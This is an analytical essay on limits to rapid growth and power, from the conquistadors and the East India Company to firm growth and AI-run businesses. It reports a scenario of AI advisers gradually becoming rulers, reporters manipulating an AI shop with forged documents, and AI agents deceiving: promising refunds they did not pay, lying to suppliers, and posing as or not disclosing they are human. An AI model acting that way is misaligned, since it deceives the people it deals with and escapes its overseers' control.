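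Cortés's first occupation of Tenochtitlan ended in defeat. His later siege succeeded after smallpox had swept through the city and probably killed Montezuma's successor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and his sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro found. The caveat about chaos still seems right for both American cases. Afonso didn't need an epidemic, but his aim was much smaller, since he wanted ports and left the empires behind them alone.

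### Failed expeditions and slower conquests

Someone at the talk asked whether any would-be conquistadors were known to have failed. Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that there were no other great empires there to attack.

Several Spanish expeditions failed. One to Yucatán in 1517 lost about half its men to the Maya. Pánfilo de Narváez landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528, and four survived. Pizarro made two voyages that conquered nothing before he succeeded, so his conquest took eight years counting from the first. The Spaniards began their conquest of Yucatán in 1527, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell 170 years later, in 1697. They had the same technology and experience that let them take Cuzco in a year, but the Maya had no central government, and so no single emperor or capital to capture.

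Another critic, citing Restall and the historians John Thornton and J. C. Sharman, denied that the Spaniards had conquered these regions in the 1500s. Most people there lived under their own rulers for generations afterwards, and the Portuguese held little more than ports. Kokotajlo replied that a people is conquered once its "window of opportunity" for resistance closes, meaning it has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst effects come a century later. This is a sensible definition for anyone worried about losing control of AI, but it makes conquests harder to date. In Peru the window was still open in 1536, when Manco Inca besieged Cuzco, so the conquest took at least four years by this measure.

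*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that political control can come before rapid economic growth. Its example is that Europeans controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world economic growth picked up much later. Kokotajlo later wrote that he took seriously Paul Christiano's objection to this example. The objection was probably the one raised in the discussion of the post, that growth in Europe had already sped up by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, and even the first rate was very fast compared with earlier millennia.

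Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries are a better measure than the whole world, and that the case supported him less than he had thought. He still believed that by 1700 it was too late to stop European dominance. The objection matters less for the conquests of Mexico and Peru, because the Aztec and Inca capitals had both fallen by 1533 and Spain's population grew by only 0.13% a year between 1500 and 1700, hardly faster than before.

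### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the clearest case of a firm that turned trade into rule. London merchants founded it in 1600, and for its first century and a half it mostly traded goods. But in 1686 it went to war with the Mughal empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. The emperor made the Company pay a fine and ask for pardon before it could trade again.

By the 1750s the empire had broken up into provinces whose rulers hardly obeyed the emperor. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it and joined a plot against Siraj. The plotters included Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders, and the province's leading bankers. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against Siraj's army of perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar's troops stood aside. The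 Company made Mir Jafar ruler, and he paid Clive £234,000 for his help.

Eight years later, after the Company won another victory, the emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. From then on its power could compound, because taxes paid for soldiers, who won territory that brought in more taxes. Clive expected a surplus of more than £1.6 million a year.

The East India Company's advantage compounded slowly. A famine killed a large part of Bengal's population around 1770, and in 1772 the Company was so short of cash that it had to ask the British government for a loan. Parliament lent the money and began to supervise the Company. Indian states had learned to fight in the European style, with good artillery and sometimes French officers. One of them, Mysore, destroyed a Company force in 1780, and the Company needed four wars to defeat it. The Company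 captured Delhi in 1803, broke its last great rival, the Marathas, in 1818, and annexed Punjab in 1849.

The Company therefore took about 60 years from Plassey to gain control of much of India. Its army had nearly 200,000 men in 1803. If it started from the 3,000 at Plassey, it doubled about every seven or eight years, while Cortés's army doubled about every three months. In 1858, after a major rebellion, the British government took over the Company's territory.

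The Company's advantage was that it could borrow from Indian bankers and pay its soldiers on time, which many of its rivals could not. Its military technology was only a little better than theirs. Wealth helped, but the Company had also been rich in 1686. By 1757 the Mughal empire had broken up, and powerful people in Bengal were willing to help a foreign company install a new ruler.

### When money bought little power

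Pablo Escobar had far more money than most Colombian politicians. He paid for housing and football pitches in poor parts of Medellín, and in 1982 he won election as an alternate member of Congress, who stands in when the main member is absent. Luis Carlos Galán, a reformer in the Liberal Party, had already expelled him from his political movement. In 1983 the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, denounced Escobar as a drug trafficker, and the newspaper *El Espectador* reprinted the story of his 1976 arrest for smuggling. Congress lifted his immunity, and he left politics in January 1984, about 18 months after taking his seat.

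Escobar's seat had made his money easier to investigate. Violence later won him a ban on extradition, which the seat had not done. After his gunmen killed Lara Bonilla in 1984, the president began extraditing Colombians to the United States for trial, which he had previously opposed. In June 1991, after seven years of bombings, kidnappings and murders, the assembly writing a new constitution banned extradition, and Escobar surrendered the same day. Money and terror had enabled him to block extradition but not to govern. Police killed him two and a half years after his surrender, and Congress lifted the ban in 1997.

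Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, tried to buy political influence through donations that appeared legal. He gave about $40 million in his own name to American campaigns for the 2022 elections, which made him one of the largest donors in the country. Prosecutors later said that he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations, some of it through colleagues who gave in their own names. A group he funded spent over $10 million to support Carrick Flynn in a primary election in Oregon, but Flynn got about 18% of the vote and the winner, a state legislator, got about 37%. Bankman-Fried testified before Congress and met senior officials, but the cryptocurrency law he wanted did not pass.

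A donor can't sue a politician who takes the money and votes the other way, so donations are a little like the illegal contracts Reuter described, which no court will enforce. Politicians who want another donation have some reason to help the donor. When FTX collapsed, that reason disappeared within days, and many politicians who had taken Bankman-Fried's money promised to return it or give it to charity.

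### Berlusconi in 1994

Silvio Berlusconi turned a business fortune into the leadership of Italy's government. He owned the country's three biggest private television channels, the company that sold their advertising and a leading football club, AC Milan. On 26 January 1994 he announced that he was entering politics. His new party, Forza Italia, won 21% of the vote in March, more than any other, and he became prime minister in May, three and a half months after the announcement.

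Berlusconi's advantage had taken much longer to build. He made his first money in property in the 1960s and moved into television in the late 1970s. Friendly politicians protected his channels from judges who tried to restrict them. His advertising salesmen helped to set up the party's local organisation, so it began with offices and staff all over the country.

Berlusconi also had an opening that advertising could not have created. From 1992 a series of corruption investigations destroyed the parties that had governed Italy for decades and left millions of their voters without a party. A new electoral law rewarded alliances. The left expected to win, but Berlusconi made one pact with the Northern League in the north and another with the post-fascist National Alliance in the south, although the two parties disliked each other. Both entered government for the first time.

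Berlusconi's power was much more limited than a conqueror's. The Northern League withdrew its support in December 1994, and he resigned after about seven months in office, when prosecutors were already investigating him. He lost the 1996 election, returned to office in 2001, and governed for most of the following decade despite losing again in 2006.

### Divisions, allies and late opposition

| Case | Result | Existing division | Allies who gained | Opponents' response |
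|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–21 | Control of the capital in about 2 years | Aztecs against their subjects and neighbours | Tlaxcala and others | Fought him only after he had entered the capital |
| Pizarro, 1532–33 | Control of the capital in about 1 year | Civil war between two brothers | Inca factions | Large revolt only in 1536 |
| East India Company, 1686–90 | Defeat | Little the Company could use | Hardly any | Immediate |
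| East India Company, from 1757 | Control of Bengal in 8 years, of much of India in about 60 | Rulers against their commanders, bankers and neighbours | Mir Jafar, bankers, some Indian states | Mostly separate, and often late |
| Escobar, 1982–84 | A seat for about 18 months | Little he could use | A few politicians | Strong within a year |
| Bankman-Fried, 2020–22 | Access, but no control | Close contests between the parties | Candidates, for as long as he paid | Hardly needed |
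| Berlusconi, 1994 | Government in under 4 months | Collapse of the ruling parties | Northern League, National Alliance | Two months before the vote |

In every successful case, the newcomer exploited an open political division that already existed. The newcomer's allies expected to gain something that the old order would not give them, and those who stood to lose either noticed late or misjudged what they saw. The Aztecs, for example, did not know what Cortés was willing to do, although they knew where he was almost from the day he landed.

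The pattern is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The cases were chosen because of how they ended, and a historian can find a division in almost any society. Nobody has counted the divided countries where an ambitious outsider with money or better weapons got nowhere. The most useful comparison is between the East India Company's two attempts, because it was the same kind of firm both times but the political situation had changed. More division doesn't always make conquest faster, though. The Maya were more divided than the Incas and resisted for much longer. Division seems to help an outsider most when there is also a central government to capture.

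Kokotajlo suggests that AI could gain power in a similar way. He imagines one group of people with AI advisers defeating another group without them, rather than a war between humans and robots, while the advisers gradually become the real rulers. Such an AI would not need wealth of its own, because its allies would already have money and armies. It would need a faction that expected to gain by following its advice, and opponents who did not understand the danger in time. The second condition may be harder to meet than it was for Pizarro, because governments and AI companies already discuss the possibility of an AI takeover in public, whereas the Incas had never heard of Cortés.

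## Organizational limits: managers, hiring and coordination

Almost every fast rise so far depended on recruiting people. Cortés needed allies, Conti needed staff, and Google needed engineers and salespeople. Someone had to find, train and coordinate these people, and whoever could do that usually had other work already. An AI system seems more likely to escape this limit than any other limit, because its owner can copy it.

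### Why growth in one year slows the next

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that management limits a firm's growth even when it has plenty of customers and money. She described a firm as "a collection of individuals who have experience working together" (quoted in Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007, *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*). Managers hired from outside lack that shared experience, and only the existing managers can pass it on, which leaves them less time to plan the next expansion. Economists call the resulting slowdown the Penrose effect.

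Suppose a firm has 100 managers, and running the existing business takes 80% of their time, which leaves 20 manager-years for training. If training each new manager takes 0.4 of a manager-year, the firm can hire 50 and grow by 50%. The larger business needs 120 manager-years the next year. If the recruits are still only half as productive as the veterans, the firm has 125 manager-years available and only five left for training. It can hire just 12 more managers and grows by 8%. In the third year the first recruits are fully productive, and growth recovers to about 41%. The need to train and absorb new managers therefore limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can eventually become.

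Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, tested whether past growth holds back later growth, using data on 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019. They measured growth by the number of employees, excluding those who joined through acquisitions, and compared each firm's growth with its own growth in other years. The coefficient on the previous year's growth was −0.44, so a firm that grew 10 percentage points faster than usual in one year grew about 4.4 points slower in the next. An earlier study of 11,525 Swedish firms between 1987 and 1996 also found this effect.

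The true effect is probably smaller than the estimated −0.44. Measuring a firm against its own average over a few years makes a fast year look as if it caused slow ones, because if one year is above the average, the others must on average be below it. Even if growth were pure chance, a firm observed four times would show a coefficient of about −0.25, and the Dutch firms appear about four times on average. The estimate is further from zero than that, so some real slowing probably remains. The coefficient was −0.50 for firms with fewer than 11 employees and −0.30 for the rest, but the small firms also appear in fewer years, which could explain much of the difference.

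Managers may not be the whole cause either. Lockett and colleagues argue that a growing firm also uses up the opportunities closest to its existing business and must then search in fields it knows less well. They thought this might matter more than training, and they cite the economist Paul Geroski, who doubted that the costs of absorbing new people have much visible effect on growth. Copying a good manager would remove the training delay but would not restore opportunities the firm has already used.

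Firms can also buy other companies, whose managers already work together. In the Swedish study, acquisitions immediately sped up the buyer's own growth. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that acquisitions slowed that growth slightly at first and raised it two to four years later, with the largest gains when the two businesses were related but not too similar.

Few companies grow fast for long. In *Long-Term Firm Growth*, Dosi, Grazzi and colleagues (2019) followed US manufacturers over about fifty years and found that only a very few kept growing unusually fast. They point out that a firm needs a series of successful inventions to do so.

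### The cost of hurrying

Some things take time even when money is plentiful. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, called this "time compression diseconomies" and gave it as one reason rivals struggle to copy a successful firm. A firm that spends twice as much on research each month for half as many months will usually end up with less know-how, so getting the same result in half the time costs more in total. Students run into the same problem if they try to fit a two-year course into one year by working twice as hard.

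The evidence suggests that this penalty is less common than the theory implies. *Time Compression (Dis)economies* (2019) examined 459 oil and gas projects from around the world between 1997 and 2010. About 88% could have saved money by finishing sooner, an average of $6.3 million for each month, and only 12% were moving so fast that further speed would have cost more.

Oil projects are large, expensive and often similar to earlier ones, so the result may not carry over to a company inventing something new. If it does carry over, recorded growth rates partly reflect ordinary delay, and a better-run organisation could have grown faster without any new technology.

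### Brooks's law

Adding people can even slow the work down. Fred Brooks managed the development of an operating system for IBM's computers in the 1960s, and in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of the people who must teach them. They also add to the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other, which for a team of *n* people is:

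links = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people, a team of 40 has 780, and a team of 80 has 3,160. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair needs half an hour a week to stay coordinated. In a team of 10, each person spends four and a half hours coordinating, and the team gets 355 hours of other work done. A team of 40 gets 820 hours done, which is about the most any team can manage under these assumptions. A team of 60 gets only 630 hours done. In a team of 80, each person has half an hour left for other work, and the team gets 40 hours done, as much as one person working alone.

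Companies limit who talks to whom because the number of links between people grows much faster than headcount. Connecting every pair among 1,000 people takes 499,500 links, but only 999 are needed if everyone except the head reports to one manager. Information then passes through several people on its way up, though, and each of them leaves something out. If every level passes on 90% of what matters, about two-thirds is left after four levels.

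### Headcount at the fastest-growing companies

The table compares growth in revenue and staff at four of the fastest-growing companies, with revenue not adjusted for inflation. Google's and Nvidia's figures come from their annual accounts. Headcounts for the two AI labs are rough figures from the press and the companies, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

| Company | Period | Revenue, annual multiple | Staff | Staff, annual multiple | Revenue per employee |
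|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2002–2005 | 2.4x | 682 to 5,680 | 2.0x | $0.6 million to $1.1 million |
| Nvidia | fiscal 2023–2025 | 2.2x | 26,200 to 36,000 | 1.2x | $1.0 million to $3.6 million |
| OpenAI | 2022–2025 | 7.7x | about 375 to 4,500 | 2.3x | $0.1 million to $2.9 million |
| Anthropic | 2023–2025 | 10.6x | about 250 to 2,500 | 3.2x | $0.2 million to $1.8 million |

Google's staff grew almost as fast as its revenue. At the AI labs, revenue grew several times faster than staff, because they can serve new customers with the same model and mostly need more computers to do so. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them, so its headcount leaves out many of the people behind its sales. Companies that grow this way still depend on other organisations being able to expand.

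Staff numbers grew at much more similar rates than revenue did, and no company in the table quadrupled its workforce in an average year. When a workforce grows 3.2x a year, more than two-thirds of employees have been there less than a year. Four companies are too few to establish a maximum, but the pattern is what Penrose would have expected. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than Google's because Anthropic needed fewer new people for each extra dollar of sales, and it may not have been any better at absorbing them.

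### The argument from copying

An AI system would not need to train recruits the way people do. The economists Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs explain in *Transformative AI and Firms* (2025) that experts often can't put what they know into words, so a firm has to ration their time and send them only the hardest problems. An AI system's skill is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights can copy the skill without explaining it. In the invented firm with 100 managers, the slowdown would disappear if recruits needed no training and were fully productive from the first day.

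In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argued that big firms have advantages such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but can't grow without limit because the people in them want different things. Managers hide bad news, employees work for promotion, and firms pay for audits and supervision to keep this in check. Copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about anything a person can, would share the same goals if they all served the same person, so they could ask each other for the truth. Dai saw no efficiency reason why one AGI should not run the whole economy.

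The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that his own difficulties in large companies came from plans too big and complicated for him to understand, rather than from conflicting goals. He argued that explaining such a plan to everyone would take a lot of effort even if they were all perfectly loyal. Wei Dai replied that a firm could let its divisions run like separate companies, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordination is worth the effort. Shah became more convinced that conflicting goals were the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

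The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea to managers in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every piece of code and answer every customer, and a central AI would absorb what they learned. A firm could also copy a whole team that had worked well together, so the new team would already have the shared experience Penrose discusses. Computing power, rather than talent, would then limit growth. The essay is speculation, and Patel gives it only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

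He also sees a limit that copying would not remove. A firm needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide today, and a firm that grows too large may plan efficiently for things nobody wants. The owners would also have a new problem, since an AI management that knew everything about the company would report to shareholders who knew almost nothing about it.

### What copying leaves in place

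Copies of an AI system would still have to tell each other what they had learned since they were copied. Suppose 1,000 copies each write a 500-word note every day and read everyone else's. Each copy reads about half a million words a day, which would take a person more than 30 hours but an AI system perhaps a few minutes. Together they read 500 million words a day, and 10,000 copies would read 50 billion. Brooks's arithmetic still holds for AI, though each link takes much less time. An AI firm could be far larger than a human one before it needed layers of management, but at some size it would probably need them too.

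Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of the errors in a document, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. If the reviewers are copies that overlook the same things, they may miss one in ten no matter how many of them read it. Giving the copies different instructions or mixing different models would help, but it would also make the reviewers somewhat less alike, and Wei Dai's argument depends on their being alike.

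People would still have to check some of the work, and every step they do limits the speed of the whole project. If an AI system does nine-tenths of a project instantly and people do the last tenth at their usual speed, the project finishes at most ten times sooner. Owners who trusted the system more could check less and go faster. Customers, suppliers and officials outside the company also work at human speed. Chatterji and colleagues list the speed of the outside world, and the limits set by people and physical laws, among the things that more intelligence would not remove. They also expect established firms to spend heavily on reorganising their work around AI, which would take skilled people away from current production and give new firms an opening.

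### Businesses run by AI

The best-known trial of an AI manager, Project Vend, began in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a small shop with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, emailed suppliers and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

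Claudius started with about $1,000 and had less than $800 after roughly a month. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful goods, but it was bad at making money. It didn't accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online. It bought metal cubes after an employee asked for one, then sold them for less than it had paid. Employees talked it into discounts and free items. For about a day, it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

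In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models and had better records of stock and customers. The shop also opened in New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic found that it helped a great deal to make the agent follow some of the same fixed procedures that human businesses use, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

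Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about eternity all night. Seymour was also a version of Claude, so it was a weak check on Claudius's tendency to please customers. People could still fool the system. Claudius was ready to sign a contract for future delivery of onions, a type of contract American law has banned since 1958, and it offered a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

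Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tried much harder to trick a similar shop in their newsroom in late 2025. They persuaded it to give its stock away, partly by forging documents from an invented board of directors, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Most customers would not normally do this, but a large business attracts people who make their living by cheating it.

Andon Labs has also built a simulation, Vending-Bench, to compare models under the same conditions. In the first version, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The model had to order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full, usually over several simulated months. Each model had five attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once, but Claude's worst attempt ended with $476.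 Models sometimes misread a delivery date and never recovered. In one attempt, Claude decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

A later version runs for a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in late 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, roughly eight times as much as Opus 4.6 made. Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly, by promising refunds it didn't pay and falsely telling suppliers that it bought only from them.

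Turning $500 into $8,000 in a year is a 16-fold gain. That is faster than Anthropic grew in 2025, but the comparison means little because a vending machine has so little capacity. These trials test whether a model can run a small business for months without a serious mistake, not how fast it could expand one.

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with human employees. It gave an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and a $100,000 budget. Luna chose the products, hired people to decorate, interviewed applicants by phone and took on two employees. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. A café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona on a Google model, opened the same month. According to press reports in May, the café had sold about $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of about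 $21,000. Much of the money had gone on setup. Mona had also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the small café.

A few weeks is too short to judge a shop or a café, since many new ones lose money for longer than that. Both agents could recruit and direct people, as managers do in an ordinary firm. But neither trial shows that the agents could do this faster than a competent person, and the new employees still needed time to learn the work.

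### Very small companies with large sales

Some companies already need few employees because they use software and outside contractors. According to the audited accounts of Fenix International, the British company behind the subscription website OnlyFans, users paid about $7.2 billion through the site in the year to November 2024. The company kept about $1.4 billion of that as revenue and had fewer than 50 employees, or roughly $30 million of revenue per employee. But several million people made the videos and photographs that users paid for, and contractors checked the content. How fast the company grew depended on how many creators joined, even though it never had to hire them.

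Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, comes closer to one person working with AI. Matthew Gallagher started it in September 2024 with about $20,000 and used AI tools to write the software, make the advertisements and answer customers. *The New York Times* saw its financial records and reported sales of $401 million in 2025, the company's first full year, with a profit margin of about 16%. Gallagher's brother was the only other employee. Hims & Hers, a competitor, had about 2,400 employees and $2.4 billion in sales.

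Other companies did most of Medvi's work, supplying the doctors, prescriptions, medicines and deliveries, and they had to employ people to do it. Medvi also sold in a booming market, since millions of Americans already wanted these drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration sent it a warning letter in early 2026 about misleading claims for its drugs, and journalists found advertisements with invented doctors and AI-altered photographs of patients. Some of its sales may therefore have come from claims that an honest company would not have made.

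Medvi still shows that a founder can get around the Penrose effect by contracting work out to existing companies. An AI system with one superior skill could do the same, and might need no staff of its own. But its partners would have to grow to keep up with it, and other companies could hire the same partners. Chatterji and colleagues expect that any business a single founder can build with very capable AI will soon face competitors who use AI just as cheaply.

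## Market limits: demand, imitation and building ahead of sales

Medvi could grow without staff because millions of Americans already wanted the drugs it sold. A company with a new kind of product has to wait for customers to want it, and competitors start copying it in the meantime. The company may also have to build factories or order computers long before it knows how much it will sell.

### How quickly customers adopt

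In 1969 the marketing professor Frank Bass published a model of how a new product spreads. Some people buy it on their own initiative, and others buy it because people they know already have it:

rate of new purchases = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of eventual customers who already have the product. The number p measures how readily people buy it on their own, and q measures how strongly existing customers influence the rest. In studies of past products, mostly household goods, p averages about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. With those values and 10 million eventual customers, about 360,000 people buy in the first year. The table compares this average product with three more appealing ones.

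| Product | Share of market after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to reach half the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4% | 15% | 33% | 6.6 years |
| p doubled | 7% | 27% | 52% | 4.8 years |
| q doubled | 4% | 27% | 66% | 4.2 years |
| Both doubled | 9% | 44% | 81% | 3.3 years |

These averages probably make adoption look faster than it usually is, because nobody can fit a curve to a product that hardly anyone bought.

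Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people and institutions also limit how fast AI can spread. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading most firms to use the tool is diffusion. The essay's main historical example is electricity, from which factories gained little for nearly 40 years after the first power stations because they had to rebuild their workshops around it. Narayanan and Kapoor later restated their argument in a newsletter of the same name, adding that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so these limits would still apply if AI systems learned to improve themselves.

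ChatGPT probably spread faster than an average product, but much of its record came from the size of its market and from its price, because most users paid nothing. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by a common estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. By July 2025 about 700 million people used it every week, or roughly 10% of the world's adults. An average product in Bass's model would have reached 13% of its market in those 32 months. But not every adult was in ChatGPT's market, since OpenAI doesn't offer it in China and many people have no internet access. In a market of perhaps 3.5 billion people, its share would be 20%.

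Programmers started paying for AI much sooner than most other customers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached a run rate of $1 billion within six months and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group. In a 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed this to programmers being socially and technically close to the people who build AI and liking to try new tools. A bank or insurer could gain a great deal from models already on sale, but a company of 100,000 people takes time to change how it works.

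Amodei also described how the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to write clinical trial reports, which normally took about nine weeks. Claude could write one in five minutes, but a person then took a few days to check it, so the whole job became only about 15–20 times faster even though the writing was thousands of times faster.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks people use slow diffusion as an excuse for what the models can't yet do. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, his February 2026 interview with Amodei, he pointed out that an AI can read a company's whole message archive in minutes, and that a firm that has checked one copy can hire many more without risking a worse one. Companies hire people all the time, and he argued that AI should be easier to take on.

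Amodei replied that a programmer at a large company could start using Claude Code as easily as one at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt it many months earlier. Large companies need approval from their lawyers and security staff, and their leaders must explain the cost to the managers below them. This is good evidence of friction, because the product and the task are the same and only the buyer differs. But Amodei's company sells the product, and the delay he describes is months, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's example took decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI similar to earlier technologies.

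An AI could speed up adoption by being more persuasive. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the pairs where one side did better. But winning over one person in a debate is easier than getting several departments to approve a purchase. Patel suggested that AI systems could start their own companies if existing ones didn't want them. An AI-run bank would not have to persuade another bank to reorganise, but it would still have to persuade people to move their savings.

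### How quickly competitors copy

When a company earns high profits, other companies try to copy whatever produces them. The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French estimated in 2000 that an American company's profitability closes about 38% of the gap to its expected level each year. At that rate, a firm earning 30% on its capital with an expected level of 10% would earn about 22% a year later and 12% after five years. Some firms have a higher expected level than others, and in the 1980s Dennis Mueller found that certain large manufacturers had stayed unusually profitable for decades. Competition seems to remove most of an exceptional profit within a few years, but not always all of it.

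Copying is usually cheaper than inventing. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues studied 48 new products in a 1981 paper and found that imitators spent about 65% as much as the inventors and took about 70% as long. Competitors copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

Technological leads also became shorter during the twentieth century. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort (2001) measured how long the first seller of each of 46 major new products had the market to itself. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. The United States had strong reasons to keep the atomic bomb secret, but the Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested one in August 1949, about four years after the first American test in July 1945.

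Leads in AI have been even shorter. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar ability that anyone could download. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic was "very far ahead" on model quality (*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Mowshowitz describes the next quarter as a rough patch for Anthropic, when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. He thought Anthropic had the best model again once it released Opus 5.5 in September.

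Selling a product gives competitors a chance to study it. They can buy a machine and take it apart, or pay for an AI model's answers and train their own model on them. This fits surveys in which American research managers rate secrecy as better protection for manufacturing processes than for products. Selling the secret itself is even harder. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until he knows it, and by then he has no reason to pay.

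A company that keeps its method to itself avoids these problems but can earn only what it makes by using the method itself. Medallion's small capacity limited its earnings in this way. Anthropic also gave up sales by withholding its Mythos model from public release, because attackers could use the model's skill at finding security flaws. Mythos found 271 new flaws in the Firefox browser. Amodei said withholding the model had hurt the company commercially.

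Copying doesn't always remove all the profit. Amodei told Patel that he expects three or four large AI companies to remain, because a newcomer would need enormous sums and rare expertise, and its arrival would lower everyone's profits. He based this on Cournot competition, a textbook model in which each firm chooses how much to supply and the market sets the price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, *n* identical firms together earn this share of a monopolist's profit:

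share = 4n ÷ (n + 1)²

Three firms together earn 75% of a monopoly's profit, and ten earn 33%. But if firms compete on price and customers can't tell their products apart, two firms are enough to remove the profit. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) suggests that most AI work for businesses is closer to this case, because several models do it equally well and customers choose the cheapest. A shortage of computers weakens price competition, since a company that can't serve more customers gains little by charging less.

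An AI could keep its lead by improving itself faster than others could copy it. In February, Amodei guessed that coding models sped up work by 15–20%, compared with 5% six months earlier. In June he estimated 20–30%, up from 10–15% a year before. These are rough impressions, since he gave different figures for around the same time the previous year.

Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop and a competitor can copy it in 70% of that time, or 8.4 months. A leader who works 25% faster needs 9.6 months for its next model, so the competitor catches up before that model is ready. The leader would have to work at least 43% faster to stay ahead, and more than that if the competitor also used AI to speed up its work.

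### Ordering capacity before sales are known

AI companies must reserve data centres a year or two before they need them. Amodei explained the danger of this to Patel, using Anthropic as his example. Its revenue run rate was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing about 10x a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. The table shows what would happen at different levels of revenue if Anthropic had relied on that projection and agreed to buy $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027.

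| Revenue growth | Run rate at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against the yearly computing bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | $1 trillion | none |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| 5x a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| 10x a year, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that nothing could save the company from bankruptcy even at $800 billion. The shortfall would be almost as much as the roughly $220 billion that Anthropic had ever raised by the end of November 2026, and it would still have to pay its staff. He may have overstated the case. Lenders might cover one bad year for a company that was still growing fast, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $214 billion of Anthropic's actual commitments are conditional or that one side can end them. But if demand for AI fell short everywhere, Anthropic would struggle to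 rent out its spare computers.

Telecommunications companies built too far ahead of demand in the late 1990s. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5x a year, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Traffic kept growing, but Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cables across the oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with more than $12 billion of debt.

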